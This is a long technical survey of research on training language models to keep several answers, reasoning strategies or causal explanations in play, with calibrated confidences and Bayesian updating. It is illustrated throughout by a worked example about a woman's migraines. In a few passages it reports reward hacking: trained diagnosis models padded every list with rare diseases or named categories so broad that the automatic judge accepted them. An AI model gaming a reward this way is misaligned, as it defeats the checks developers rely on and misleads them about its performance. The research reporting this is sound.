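An exploration bonus is an extra reward for trying something unfamiliar. Song and colleagues measure familiarity by counting how often a model has given each final answer. Counting chains of thought would not work, because almost every chain is new. Final answers repeat more often. Even with many samples, their models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average.

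In the simplest version, an answer that the model has already given N times for a problem earns a bonus of 1/√N, up to a maximum of 1. This helped the models solve more of the training problems but did not consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspected that the bonus kept sending the model back to answers already found to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus if the model has given it fewer than four times and a penalty if the model has given it more than four times.

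Another version penalises an answer only for each time it is repeated in the current batch. This raised the average number of distinct answers in a batch of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems, but left it at about 2.3 on solved ones. Both the constant and the batch penalty improved test accuracy over ordinary training, and the batch penalty better preserved the benefit of taking many samples.

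A bonus for new answers can discourage rival causal models when they give the same answer. Cheryl's chain and fork predict the same migraine risk for an ordinary banana day, so the batch penalty treats them as repeats. They predict different risks for days when a coin toss decides her breakfast, so the same penalty would favour keeping both. An answer-based bonus could therefore help preserve rival causal models if developers wrote questions about interventions. Song and colleagues used only mathematics problems, where most of the different answers to a question are mistakes.

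### Letting strategies compete separately

Tian and colleagues changed how training compares attempts. In ordinary GRPO, a less reliable strategy becomes less likely relative to a more reliable one, even if it sometimes succeeds. For example, a model might make 15 attempts at a geometry problem. Twelve set up equations, and 9 of those are right. The other 3 test the possible answers, and 1 of those is right. The average reward is 10/15, or about 0.67. The one successful test scores 0.33 above the average and the two failures each score 0.67 below it, for a total of −1, so training makes testing answers less likely overall.

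Multi-group policy optimisation (MUPO) first sorts the attempts into groups with similar reasoning, then compares each attempt only with others in its group. The three attempts that test answers now average 0.33, so the successful one scores 0.67 above the average and each failure scores 0.33 below it. These differences sum to zero, so training improves how the model tests answers without discouraging it from testing them. Only correct attempts earn a bonus for differing from those in other groups, so the model isn't rewarded for being unusual but wrong. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

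On the six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter MUPO model solved 51.6% of problems in one attempt and 58.8% in four, beating both Vision-R1 and the original model on both measures. A smaller trial varied only the number of groups, so it isolates their effect better. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 51.9% with one group (equivalent to ordinary GRPO), 55.4% with three and 55.0% with five.

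In one example from the MUPO paper, two models estimated the height of a building in a photograph. The model trained with GRPO added up the floors and answered 15 metres, while the MUPO model compared the building with a utility pole and correctly answered 20 metres. The variety MUPO preserves here is in how to measure the height, and the two methods don't disagree about what causes what. MUPO could in principle put Cheryl's two explanations into separate groups, but only if the embeddings used to sort the attempts differed enough between the two. If the training data always named one cause as correct, the group with the other cause would contain no successful attempts to reinforce.

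### Rewarding changes of direction within one chain

The bonuses above compare separate attempts, so each attempt can still follow a single idea from start to finish. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents *DiScO*, a method that rewards variety inside one chain of thought. The model first learns from 840 annotated examples to mark each candidate answer and each point where its reasoning changes direction, such as at the word "alternatively". Reinforcement learning then rewards the number of changes in direction, the number of candidate answers, and how many of those answers are distinct and how many are correct. Each count has an upper limit, and the final answer still earns its usual reward.

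Training raised the larger model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks only slightly, from 80.9% to 82.1%. This model has 32 billion parameters. Almost all of the gain came from two competition exams of 30 problems each, with two more problems solved on each exam. On all three benchmarks outside mathematics, the trained model did slightly worse than before. Two additions used while the model is answering brought those scores back up and raised the overall average to 83.5%. When the model reaches its length limit, they make room by cutting the oldest part of its reasoning or repeated passages.

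The 7-billion-parameter model improved far more, from 46.5% to 71.0% before the additions, but its starting score looks unreliable. The untrained model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 but 87.5% on the AMC 2023 competition, which Liang and colleagues class as harder.

Their analysis of how the smaller model corrects itself is more directly relevant to premature commitment. Two people read its solutions to 50 of the MATH-500 problems and recorded every candidate answer. When the first candidate was wrong, the trained model reached the right final answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the untrained one. It also never abandoned a correct candidate, which the untrained model did on 18% of problems.

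By the same figures, the trained model's first candidate was wrong on 24 of the 50 problems, up from 14. A reward for several distinct candidates may lead a model to write down a poor answer first and replace it later, which would inflate the recovery rate. Even so, the trained model got more of these problems right in the end, and it did so by replacing its first ideas, which a model that commits too early tends not to do.

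DiScO comes closer than the other rewards to rewarding a chain of thought that considers two explanations, but it counts candidate answers and changes of direction regardless of their causal content. A model could earn the full reward on Cheryl's question with several estimates of her migraine risk that all assume bananas cause the migraines. The reward also gives no credit for leaving two candidates open at the end.

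### Learning from several chains per question

Developers can also vary the reasoning in the examples that a model imitates. In *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs*, Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) collected up to four chains of thought for each question from GPT-3.5, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. They trained one model on examples that each joined all of a question's chains and ended with the final answer. They trained a comparison model on the same chains as separate examples, so the training differed only in whether a question's chains appeared together.

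Training on joined chains raised average accuracy by about two percentage points in four models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Most of the benefit came from the second chain. When the joined-chain models wrote only one chain, they did about as well as the comparison models, sometimes slightly better. A second chain added between 0.8 and 1.5 points, and a third and fourth added almost nothing on average.

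Puerto and colleagues also read 31 cases in which the model answered wrongly with one chain but correctly when asked for two. In 21 of them the first chain was unchanged, so the second must have corrected the answer. The second chain took a different approach in 15 of those 21 cases and repaired a step, a conclusion or a slip in the other six. The researchers had selected these cases because the second chain helped, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often a second chain is really different. They acknowledge that the training does not guarantee that the second chain will differ.

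All the reasoning chains in a training example lead to the same answer, because adding wrong ones made early results worse. A model trained this way learns that further reasoning confirms or corrects the first attempt. It never sees an example in which two good chains reach different conclusions and there isn't enough evidence to choose between them, which is the kind of example needed for Cheryl's question.

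*Diverse reasoning traces teach LLMs to make better decisions* (2026) describes a way to keep the chains from blending together. The training uses control tokens, each meant to trigger one style of reasoning. For every question, a matching step pairs each available chain with a different token, and the model learns to write that chain when it sees that token. Without the matching, the tokens can all produce much the same reasoning. On one competition problem, different tokens led the trained model to use algebra, geometry or a case-by-case analysis.

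A second stage uses reinforcement learning to choose the token for each question, without changing the reasoning. The combined method solved 58.8% of the problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination in one attempt, 6.8 points more than ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO. On the 2024 examination it solved 64.2%, a gain of 5.4 points.

The two stages could have opposite effects on causal questions. The first could teach a model one token for the deficiency explanation and another for the bananas explanation, if the examples included both. The second would then reward the model for picking whichever explanation is most often right, before it has reasoned about the case. If three explanations had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right, the model would learn to pick the most likely one every time. A developer who wanted rival explanations could skip the second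 stage and run the model on Cheryl's question once with each token.

### Reasoning that resembles a conversation

Some research suggests that reinforcement learning can also add a kind of variety, by making a single chain of thought more like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers compared each with an ordinary chat model built from the same pretrained model.

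Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of behaviour in every chain:

- asking a question and then answering it
- shifting perspective, which means moving to a different idea, assumption or approach
- conflict between perspectives, which covers disagreement, correction and tension
- reconciling conflicting views

All four were much more common in QwQ-32B than in its chat counterpart. After controlling for the problem and the length of the reasoning chain, perspective shifts were 38 percentage points more common and conflicts 29 points more common. In DeepSeek-R1, perspective shifts were 21 points more common than in its counterpart. In one chemistry problem, it corrected itself about which compound was involved, while the chat model went straight to a wrong answer.

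Kim and colleagues call this pattern a "society of thought" and argue that it helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate. To test for a causal effect, they took a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features. They chose a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle requires combining given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

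Strengthening the feature doubled accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more common, but other useful behaviours increased too. The model compared its result with the target almost six more times per puzzle and abandoned failed approaches more often.

The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy, but not that conversation is the reason. A chain and a fork both fit the result, as with Cheryl's bananas. In the chain, the feature produces a conversation between perspectives, which leads to better answers. In the fork, the feature produces conversational wording and more checking, and only the checking helps. In a statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute part of the gain to checking and similar habits. The rest is a direct effect, which could be conversation or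 anything else the feature changes.

Strengthening random conversational features raised accuracy by only 4.2 percentage points more than strengthening random features of other kinds. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from the one feature the researchers picked, not from conversational features in general.

Kim and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to small pretrained models on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts became more common without being directly rewarded, but reconciliation barely increased.

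In a further experiment, some models first learned from 500 dialogues in which two to four characters solved a puzzle together, while others learned from single-voice solutions to the same puzzles. All the solutions were correct. Both groups then went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
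| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

For Qwen, the dialogues mainly sped up early learning, since the version with no starting examples eventually caught up. For Llama, the dialogue version's lead over the monologue version was still growing at step 150. Dialogue-trained models also learned faster than models without starting examples when the task changed to spotting false political headlines, but Kim and colleagues do not report how monologue-trained models did on that task.

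These accuracy figures do not depend on Gemini's labels, but the two sets of examples differ in more than the number of voices. In the dialogue Kim and colleagues print, the characters get 20 instead of 32, notice the problem and recalculate. The matching monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it once. The dialogues may therefore have taught the models to recover from failed attempts, which a monologue can teach just as well. One way to test this would be to add monologues with the same failed attempts and corrections. If they worked as well as the dialogues, the extra characters would be unnecessary.

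The labels matter more for the claim that the chains contain separate perspectives. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, with an average correlation of 0.76. In transcripts of two-person human debates with the names removed, it also assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker. But a chain of thought has only one author, and a labeller asked to find the voices in it may treat a single line of reasoning that corrects itself as several voices. Agreement between raters can't rule this out, because they all follow the same definitions.

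Those definitions also make the counts a poor measure of rival causal models. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives whether the speaker doubts a causal claim or a calculation. The puzzles used for steering and training involve no causes to disagree about. In a chain of thought about Cheryl, one voice could object that her risk is 65 percent, not 56, and another could concede the point, while both assume that the bananas are the cause.

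## Rewarding several answers with probabilities attached

Reinforcement learning that rewards one right answer teaches a model to name the most likely cause every time. A trainer can instead ask for several answers in one reply and reward each correct one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) does this and also has the model attach a probability to each answer. This method, multi-answer reinforcement learning, is the most direct published way to train a model to state alternatives, although the alternatives are answers rather than causal models.

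### One answer with a confidence

The method extends an earlier one for single answers, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. Ordinary training pays 1 or 0 whatever the confidence, so a model loses nothing by guessing boldly.

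A model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong with confidence 0, because that earns exactly 0. An answer with probability p of being right, reported with confidence p, earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the most likely answer always earns the most. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for scoring rules with a limited penalty, such as the Brier score, but not for the logarithmic score. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake.

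The RLCR experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six datasets not used in training, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR.

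A model trained with RLCR still gives one answer per reply. When Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to the same question and added up the confidences of the different answers, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar datasets. On those datasets, the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted one another, possibly because it never had to consider them side by side.

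### Paying for every right answer on the list

In multi-answer training, the prompt requires exactly K distinct answers and tells the model to think separately about why each could be right or wrong. The model does this in one chain of thought, so it can see its earlier candidates when it looks for the next. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) had already used a similar format, with a prompt that requests every answer the model knows, each with a confidence from 0 to 10.

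The basic reward is the number of listed answers that are right. If a question has only one right answer, the model earns 1 for including it anywhere on the list. A model could exploit this by writing the same right answer three times, so a program cancels the whole reward if any two answers match.

The calibrated version subtracts the average Brier penalty on the confidences:

reward = number right − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)².

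Suppose a model gives three answers with confidences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first is right. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, so the reward is 1 − 0.117 = 0.883. If the second answer had been the only right one, the reward would have been 0.75.

This reward can preserve explanations that single-answer training removes. Among patients whose records look like Cheryl's, a deficiency causes half the cases, poor sleep 30 percent and bananas 20 percent. A model that lists all three with those probabilities receives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.67 if it lists all three but assigns confidence 1 to the deficiency and 0 to the others. But the reward preserves only as many explanations as the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for two, the best list leaves out bananas.

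### How much of the gain comes from training

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, mostly with lists of three answers. Asking for a list changes a model's answers even without multi-answer training, so the useful comparison is with other models given the same prompt. The table shows the results without the calibration penalty. In the first row, the "list" is three separate samples, and the last two columns show the accuracy of a single sample.

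| Training and prompt | Right answers per list, medical | Right answers per list, coding | First answer right, medical | First answer right, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer training, single-answer prompt | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Single-answer training, multi-answer prompt | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| No extra training, multi-answer prompt | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Multi-answer training and prompt | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

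The medical questions come from DDXPlus, which gives each patient's symptoms, history and a reference list of plausible diagnoses. Any diagnosis on that list counts as right, whether or not the patient has the disease. Multi-answer training raised the average number of right answers from 0.62 to 0.79. The prompt alone accounts for 0.05 of this gain and the training for the other 0.12.

The accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42, but it fell just as far when the single-answer model received the multi-answer prompt. So the training doesn't seem to have caused the drop, but it didn't fix it either. One likely reason is that a correct answer gets the same reward wherever it appears in the list.

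The prompt alone hurt performance more with RLCR. The accuracy of the single-answer model's first answer fell from 55% to 32%, and its average number of right answers fell from 0.65 to 0.49. Multi-answer training raised these figures to 43% and 0.77.

On coding problems, the multi-answer model's first answer was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the single-answer model. Part of that gain probably reflects a weak baseline, because even the untrained model scored 34% with the multi-answer prompt. The gain over the untrained model is still a substantial 15 points.

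Lists also use fewer tokens than repeated samples because the answers share one chain of thought. Three medical answers took an average of 677 tokens as a list and 1,191 as separate samples, and three programs took 235 as a list and 512 as separate samples. When each model gave 30 medical answers, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, while 30 separate samples contained about four.

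Some of the variety in the programs is superficial. In the study, two programs count as different if their syntax trees, which describe the structure of the code, differ. In one example, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, with slightly different intermediate steps. Only the third uses a different method, repeated division by ten.

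*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on this work, found that the variety within such lists stopped growing early in training. It argues that writing several answers in one reply makes variety possible but gives the model little incentive to produce it.

### When the confidences add up to one

A reader with a list of possible causes also needs to know how likely the list is to omit the right one. Set-level calibration compares the stated probability that at least one answer is right with how often at least one is right. If only one answer can be right, this probability is the sum of the confidences, so confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.9. If several can be right, Puri and colleagues subtract the probability that every answer is wrong from 1, which gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.685. This formula assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful for related diagnoses.

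On the medical cases, adding the Brier penalty to multi-answer training reduced the set-level calibration error from 0.13 to 0.02. On coding problems, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which is still large.

The penalty helped much less on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. The lists contained the right answer only 27% of the time, and the set-level error fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The confidence in the top answer was less reliable than after single-answer RLCR, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.13.

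Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to give confidences that summed to 1, as though the right answer had to be on its list. It can't have done this on every question, because that would have produced an error of about 0.73, but the tendency was strong enough to spoil the calibration.

The reward should have discouraged inflated confidences. Suppose the first answer has a 19% chance of being right and the other two have 4% each, which matches the overall accuracy in this experiment. Confidences that match these chances (0.19, 0.04 and 0.04) have an expected penalty of 0.08, for an average reward of 0.19. Scaling them up to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 raises the penalty to 0.17 and roughly halves the reward, to 0.10. The format rules for these questions allow any total up to 1.

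Puri and colleagues suggest that the model didn't explore enough to lose the habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* how this can happen when a model gives a single confidence. In their analysis, training's push towards a confidence value equals the probability of sampling it times the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the average.

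Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 in 98% of samples and 0.3 in the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.57 for 0.9 and 0.21 for 0.3. But training pushes the model towards 0.3 with a strength of only 0.02 × 0.353, or about 0.007, which is how often the model gives 0.3 times how far its penalty falls below the average. If the model gave the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

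Wang, Luo and colleagues examined three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Much of this tendency remained after RLCR training. The trained Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the model already uses the whole range of confidences. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, each right response gets 0.7 and each wrong one gets 0.2, so the average confidence for the question is still 0.4. The training set has equal numbers of examples at each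 confidence value, and the model learns only the confidence, not the reasoning, from wrong responses.

With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. The same approach might work for lists if the examples included some with confidences totalling 0.2 or 0.5, but the experiments used only one confidence per reply.

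### Leaving room for "none of these"

A trainer can also use this habit. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) requires the confidences to sum to 1 but adds a "None of the above" option to open-ended questions. In the HotpotQA example above, the model could then give its three answers 0.19, 0.04 and 0.04, and assign the remaining 0.73 to "None of the above". During reinforcement learning, any list that doesn't sum to 1 earns a reward of −1.

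The extra option reduced calibration error even without training. When Wang, Ma and Liu removed it from the prompt, the error on open-ended questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had an error of 0.093 when it gave the full distribution, compared with 0.254 when it gave only one answer and its confidence. Accuracy was about the same.

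These figures are for confidence in the top answer. The reward otherwise follows RLCR and apparently gives no credit for a right answer lower on the list, so the study does not test whether "none of these" would fix multi-answer training. Adding that option is still easy to try, and it suits Cheryl's question, where the true cause may be something nobody has suggested. It would not suit Chamberlin's lake basins, where several of the listed causes can be true at once.

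### How long the list should be

Requiring a fixed number of answers forces the model to pad its list when the evidence is clear. If Cheryl's coin tosses have ruled out bananas, a model that has to name three causes must include poor ones. Calibrated confidences limit the harm, because the model can give the extra causes a probability near zero. Without confidences, the reader can't tell a serious alternative from padding.

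Puri and colleagues also trained models to give two, three, four or five diagnoses without confidences. Longer lists contained more right answers, but the share of listed diagnoses that were right fell from 0.78 with two to 0.62 with five. These shares are far higher than the roughly one quarter in the main experiment, so the scoring apparently differed and only the trend is informative.

If the model chooses how many answers to list, the reward has to discourage long lists. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for ranked lists of medical answers. A reward for including the right answer anywhere produced lists of about six items. A reward that shrinks the further down the right answer appears produced lists of about 17, possibly because extra items after the right answer did not reduce the reward. When a language model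 judged whether the answers matched, this rank-based reward produced lists of four or five items, with the right answer nearer the top.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, directly penalise longer lists of diagnoses. Their reward divides a total of 1 among the positions on the list, with most of it at the top. At their setting for early diagnosis, the reward for a list of three is 0.73 if the first diagnosis is right, 0.21 if the second is and 0.06 if the third is, compared with 1 for a list containing only the right diagnosis.

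This reward can bring back the problem that lists were meant to solve. For the patients who resemble Cheryl, naming only the deficiency scores 0.50 on average, while listing all three causes in order scores 0.44. A list's average score can never exceed the probability of its most likely diagnosis, so the reward alone favours a single answer. In practice, the model still listed about seven diagnoses after training.

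Longer lists also give a model more ways to exploit the reward. Hua and colleagues found that their models added rare diseases to every case, or named categories so broad that the automatic judge accepted them for many diseases. The researchers now penalise diagnoses that contradict the case, and reject a diagnosis as too vague if it matches most entries on a list of known wrong alternatives.

### Protecting the best answer

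Someone who needs to act immediately may care more about the first answer than the rest of the list. For that user, the drop from 50% to 42% on medical cases is a real drawback. The simplest solution is to run both kinds of model, taking the recommendation from a single-answer model and the alternatives from a multi-answer one.

Training can recover some of the accuracy a model loses when asked for several answers with probabilities. On olympiad problems, Wang, Ma and Liu found that Qwen3-4B scored 67.0% when asked for a full distribution and 73.4% when asked for one answer and a confidence. After reinforcement learning, the two formats were about equal, at 74.0% and 73.7%. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the model list up to five candidate solutions and select one. Training rewards correctness first and phases in the reward for variety later, so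 the model learns to solve problems before it learns to offer alternatives.

Training a model to answer with lists can also make it worse at answering in other formats. Taveekitworachai and colleagues started with a model that gave correct short answers 43% of the time. This fell to between 19% and 30% after reinforcement learning on lists, depending on the reward. It fell to about 1% after supervised fine-tuning on lists, because the model kept writing lists when the prompt asked for one answer. A developer who wants both formats probably needs to train on both, and should test both afterwards.

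### A list of answers without mechanisms

Multi-answer training increases the variety of answers, but none of its rewards checks how each answer would produce the evidence. In one medical example from Puri and colleagues, the patient has chest pain, a fever and a rash, and is coughing up blood. The model lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis, with confidences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. It says in its reasoning that the rash might be a red herring, and it doesn't have to explain the rash under any of the three diagnoses. The reward checks only whether the names are on the reference list. Pneumonia and tuberculosis are on the list, but pulmonary embolism, which the model ranked first, is not.

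Hua and colleagues come closer to rewarding rival explanations. Their model earns a bonus of 0.1 if the tests it requests would distinguish the diagnoses on its list, according to another language model. Choosing such tests requires at least a rough prediction of their results under each diagnosis, but the model doesn't have to state those predictions. The bonus is also small compared with the reward for naming the right disease.

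Even a perfect list of named causes might not tell Cheryl whether to change her breakfast. In both of her causal models the deficiency directly causes the migraines, and only the banana's role differs, so a reply of "potassium deficiency, 0.9" would earn nearly the full reward under either. To reward answers that distinguish the two models, a trainer would have to ask for a prediction with each explanation, such as her chance of a migraine when a coin toss makes her skip the banana, and score the two predictions, 12 percent and 26 percent, against what happens.

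## Weighing rival causal models against evidence

A list of causal models with probabilities is useful only if the probabilities are updated correctly when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying each causal model's probability by the probability that model gave to the evidence, then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 1 again. A language model can attempt this calculation in its chain of thought, or it can propose the causal models and leave the calculation to an ordinary program.

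### Moving probability between three causal models

Cheryl's record also fits a third causal model, the reversed chain, in which a migraine that starts overnight causes the deficiency and the deficiency makes her want a banana. Suppose she initially gives each of the three models a probability of one third.

She then puts yes-or-no questions to advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time and whose mistakes are independent. Her first question is whether making herself eat a banana would change her risk of a migraine. Only the chain implies that it would. The adviser answers no. That answer has a probability of 0.8 under the fork, 0.2 under the chain and 0.8 under the reversed chain. Multiplying each by the model's prior probability of one third gives 0.267, 0.067 and 0.267. Dividing these products by their total, 0.6, gives updated probabilities of 0.44 for the fork, 0.11 for the chain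 and 0.44 for the reversed chain.

Next she asks whether a potassium supplement would change her risk, and this time the answer is yes. The fork and the chain both imply this, because the deficiency causes migraines in both, but the reversed chain implies that a supplement would make no difference.

| | Fork | Chain | Reversed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After "no" to the banana question | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
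| After "yes" to the supplement question | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The second answer fits the chain no better than it fits the fork, but it raises the chain's probability from 0.11 to 0.17 because the chain and the fork share the probability that the reversed chain lost. Since the rule only redistributes probability among the listed models, it can't show that all three are wrong. If poor sleep causes the migraines and nobody listed it, the probabilities will still add up to 1 and will concentrate on whichever listed model fits least badly.

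The result also depends on how reliable Cheryl thinks her advisers are. If she wrongly believed they were right 99 percent of the time, the first answer alone would lower the chain's probability to 0.005. She would make a similar mistake by asking one adviser the same question twice and counting the replies as two pieces of evidence.

### Choosing the next question

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, so three equally likely causal models have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected information of a question is how much its answer should reduce the entropy, averaged over the possible answers. It is zero if every causal model predicts the same answer.

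After the first answer, Cheryl could ask a new adviser the banana question or move on to the supplement. The table compares the two options by expected information and by how much the answer should improve her decision about bananas. The last column uses the encyclopedia's values, in which a banana adds one unit of enjoyment and a migraine takes away twenty.

| Next question | Expected information | Expected benefit to the banana decision |
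|---|---|---|
| Would eating a banana change her risk? (new adviser) | 0.11 bits | 0.50 units |
| Would a supplement change her risk? | 0.27 bits | 0.23 units |
| How often does a migraine follow an ordinary banana day? | 0 bits | 0 units |

The supplement question is more than twice as informative but less than half as useful for deciding about breakfast. Much of its information helps distinguish the fork from the reversed chain, and bananas are harmless in both. With the chain's probability at 0.11, avoiding bananas is still slightly better because a migraine would be so bad. Another "no" from a new adviser would lower that probability to 0.03 and make eating them the better choice. The ranking of the questions could change if she were also considering supplements.

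Some days of her coin-toss experiment are also more informative than others. If she considers the fork and the chain equally likely, she can expect about 0.12 bits of information from a day when she is assigned to eat a banana, but only 0.02 bits from a day when she is assigned to skip it. This is because the models' predictions differ more for the first kind of day (26 versus 65 percent) than for the second (26 versus 12 percent). On average, she would need about 15 mornings of coin tosses to raise the probability of the true model from 50 to 95 percent.

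### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, weigh rival causal models outside the language model. In their method, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), a language model reads a description of which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes up to eight causal graphs. A separate program gives the graphs equal probabilities.

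The program then considers every question of the form "Does this variable change if someone sets that one?" It works out the answer each graph predicts by deleting the arrows into the variable being set and checking whether a path of arrows still leads from it to the other variable. It chooses the question with the highest expected information, asks the language model three times and takes the majority answer. It then multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted this answer by 0.9 and the probability of every other graph by 0.1. The loop ends when the probabilities have concentrated enough, or after 20 rounds.

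With this design, the program can't lose a graph or make an arithmetic error, and anyone can rerun the calculation with different starting probabilities. But the evidence still comes from the language model. A-CBO assumes the same 10 percent error rate for a small, weak model as for a strong one, so it will update too strongly on the weak model's answers. Three votes from one model also do little to remove an error that the model makes every time.

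Roy and Parbhoo tested A-CBO on Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which a model must judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations and independences. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, had an F1 score of 34.2 out of 100 when asked directly and 93.2 with A-CBO. Other researchers had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 200,000 examples, and it scored 92.0.

That gain is large, but it is doubtful that the Bayesian updating produced it. In Corr2Cause, a claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the premises. "Bananas cause the deficiency" therefore counts as false for Cheryl's record, because the fork also fits it. A-CBO narrows its list to one graph and checks the claim there, so it would get this question wrong if it settled on the chain. A program that kept every compatible graph and checked the claim in each would need no probabilities.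 The comparison with direct prompting doesn't separate the benefit of checking claims against explicit graphs from the benefit of weighing those graphs.

### A theorem about what fine-tuning cannot do

Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that training a language model to do the weighing itself must eventually fail. The proof treats a trained model as a scorer that compares cases through a fixed measure of similarity, called a kernel. If two cases have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most

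Bκ√(2δ),

where B limits the size of the learned weights and κ limits the size of the features they act on. As δ approaches zero, so does the gap. Roy and Parbhoo argue that descriptions of large causal graphs are almost identical word for word, with δ shrinking in proportion to 1/d² for d variables. On this argument, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and examples in the prompt all become useless as graphs grow.

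The bound follows from a standard inequality if the two cases have feature vectors of equal length, a condition the theorem does not state. It is less clear whether the bound applies to real fine-tuning, because it requires "lazy" training, in which the model stays so close to its starting point that its internal measure of similarity hardly changes. Training that builds new features can give two similar-looking texts very different internal representations, and Roy and Parbhoo accept that leaving the lazy regime would be a way to avoid the bound. Negation is another reason for doubt, since models can learn to respond to an added "not" that reverses the meaning of a long paragraph by changing only one word.

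Their illustration doesn't support the theorem either. It uses a chain and a fork, which they describe as having identical premises but needing opposite labels. Those two graphs are Markov equivalent, so no method can separate them from the premises, with or without a kernel. Corr2Cause's own rule also always assigns the same label when the premises and the claim are identical.

Asking about interventions doesn't solve this problem for A-CBO. Suppose the language model sees only the premises and has to say whether the third variable changes when someone sets the first. The right answer is yes for the chain and no for the fork. Either answer is right for one and wrong for the other, so the language model is right exactly half the time over an equal mix of the two. A-CBO is guaranteed to converge only if the answers are right more than half the time. With named variables such as bananas and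 potassium, the language model could use background knowledge to do better, but an abstract benchmark removes that advantage.

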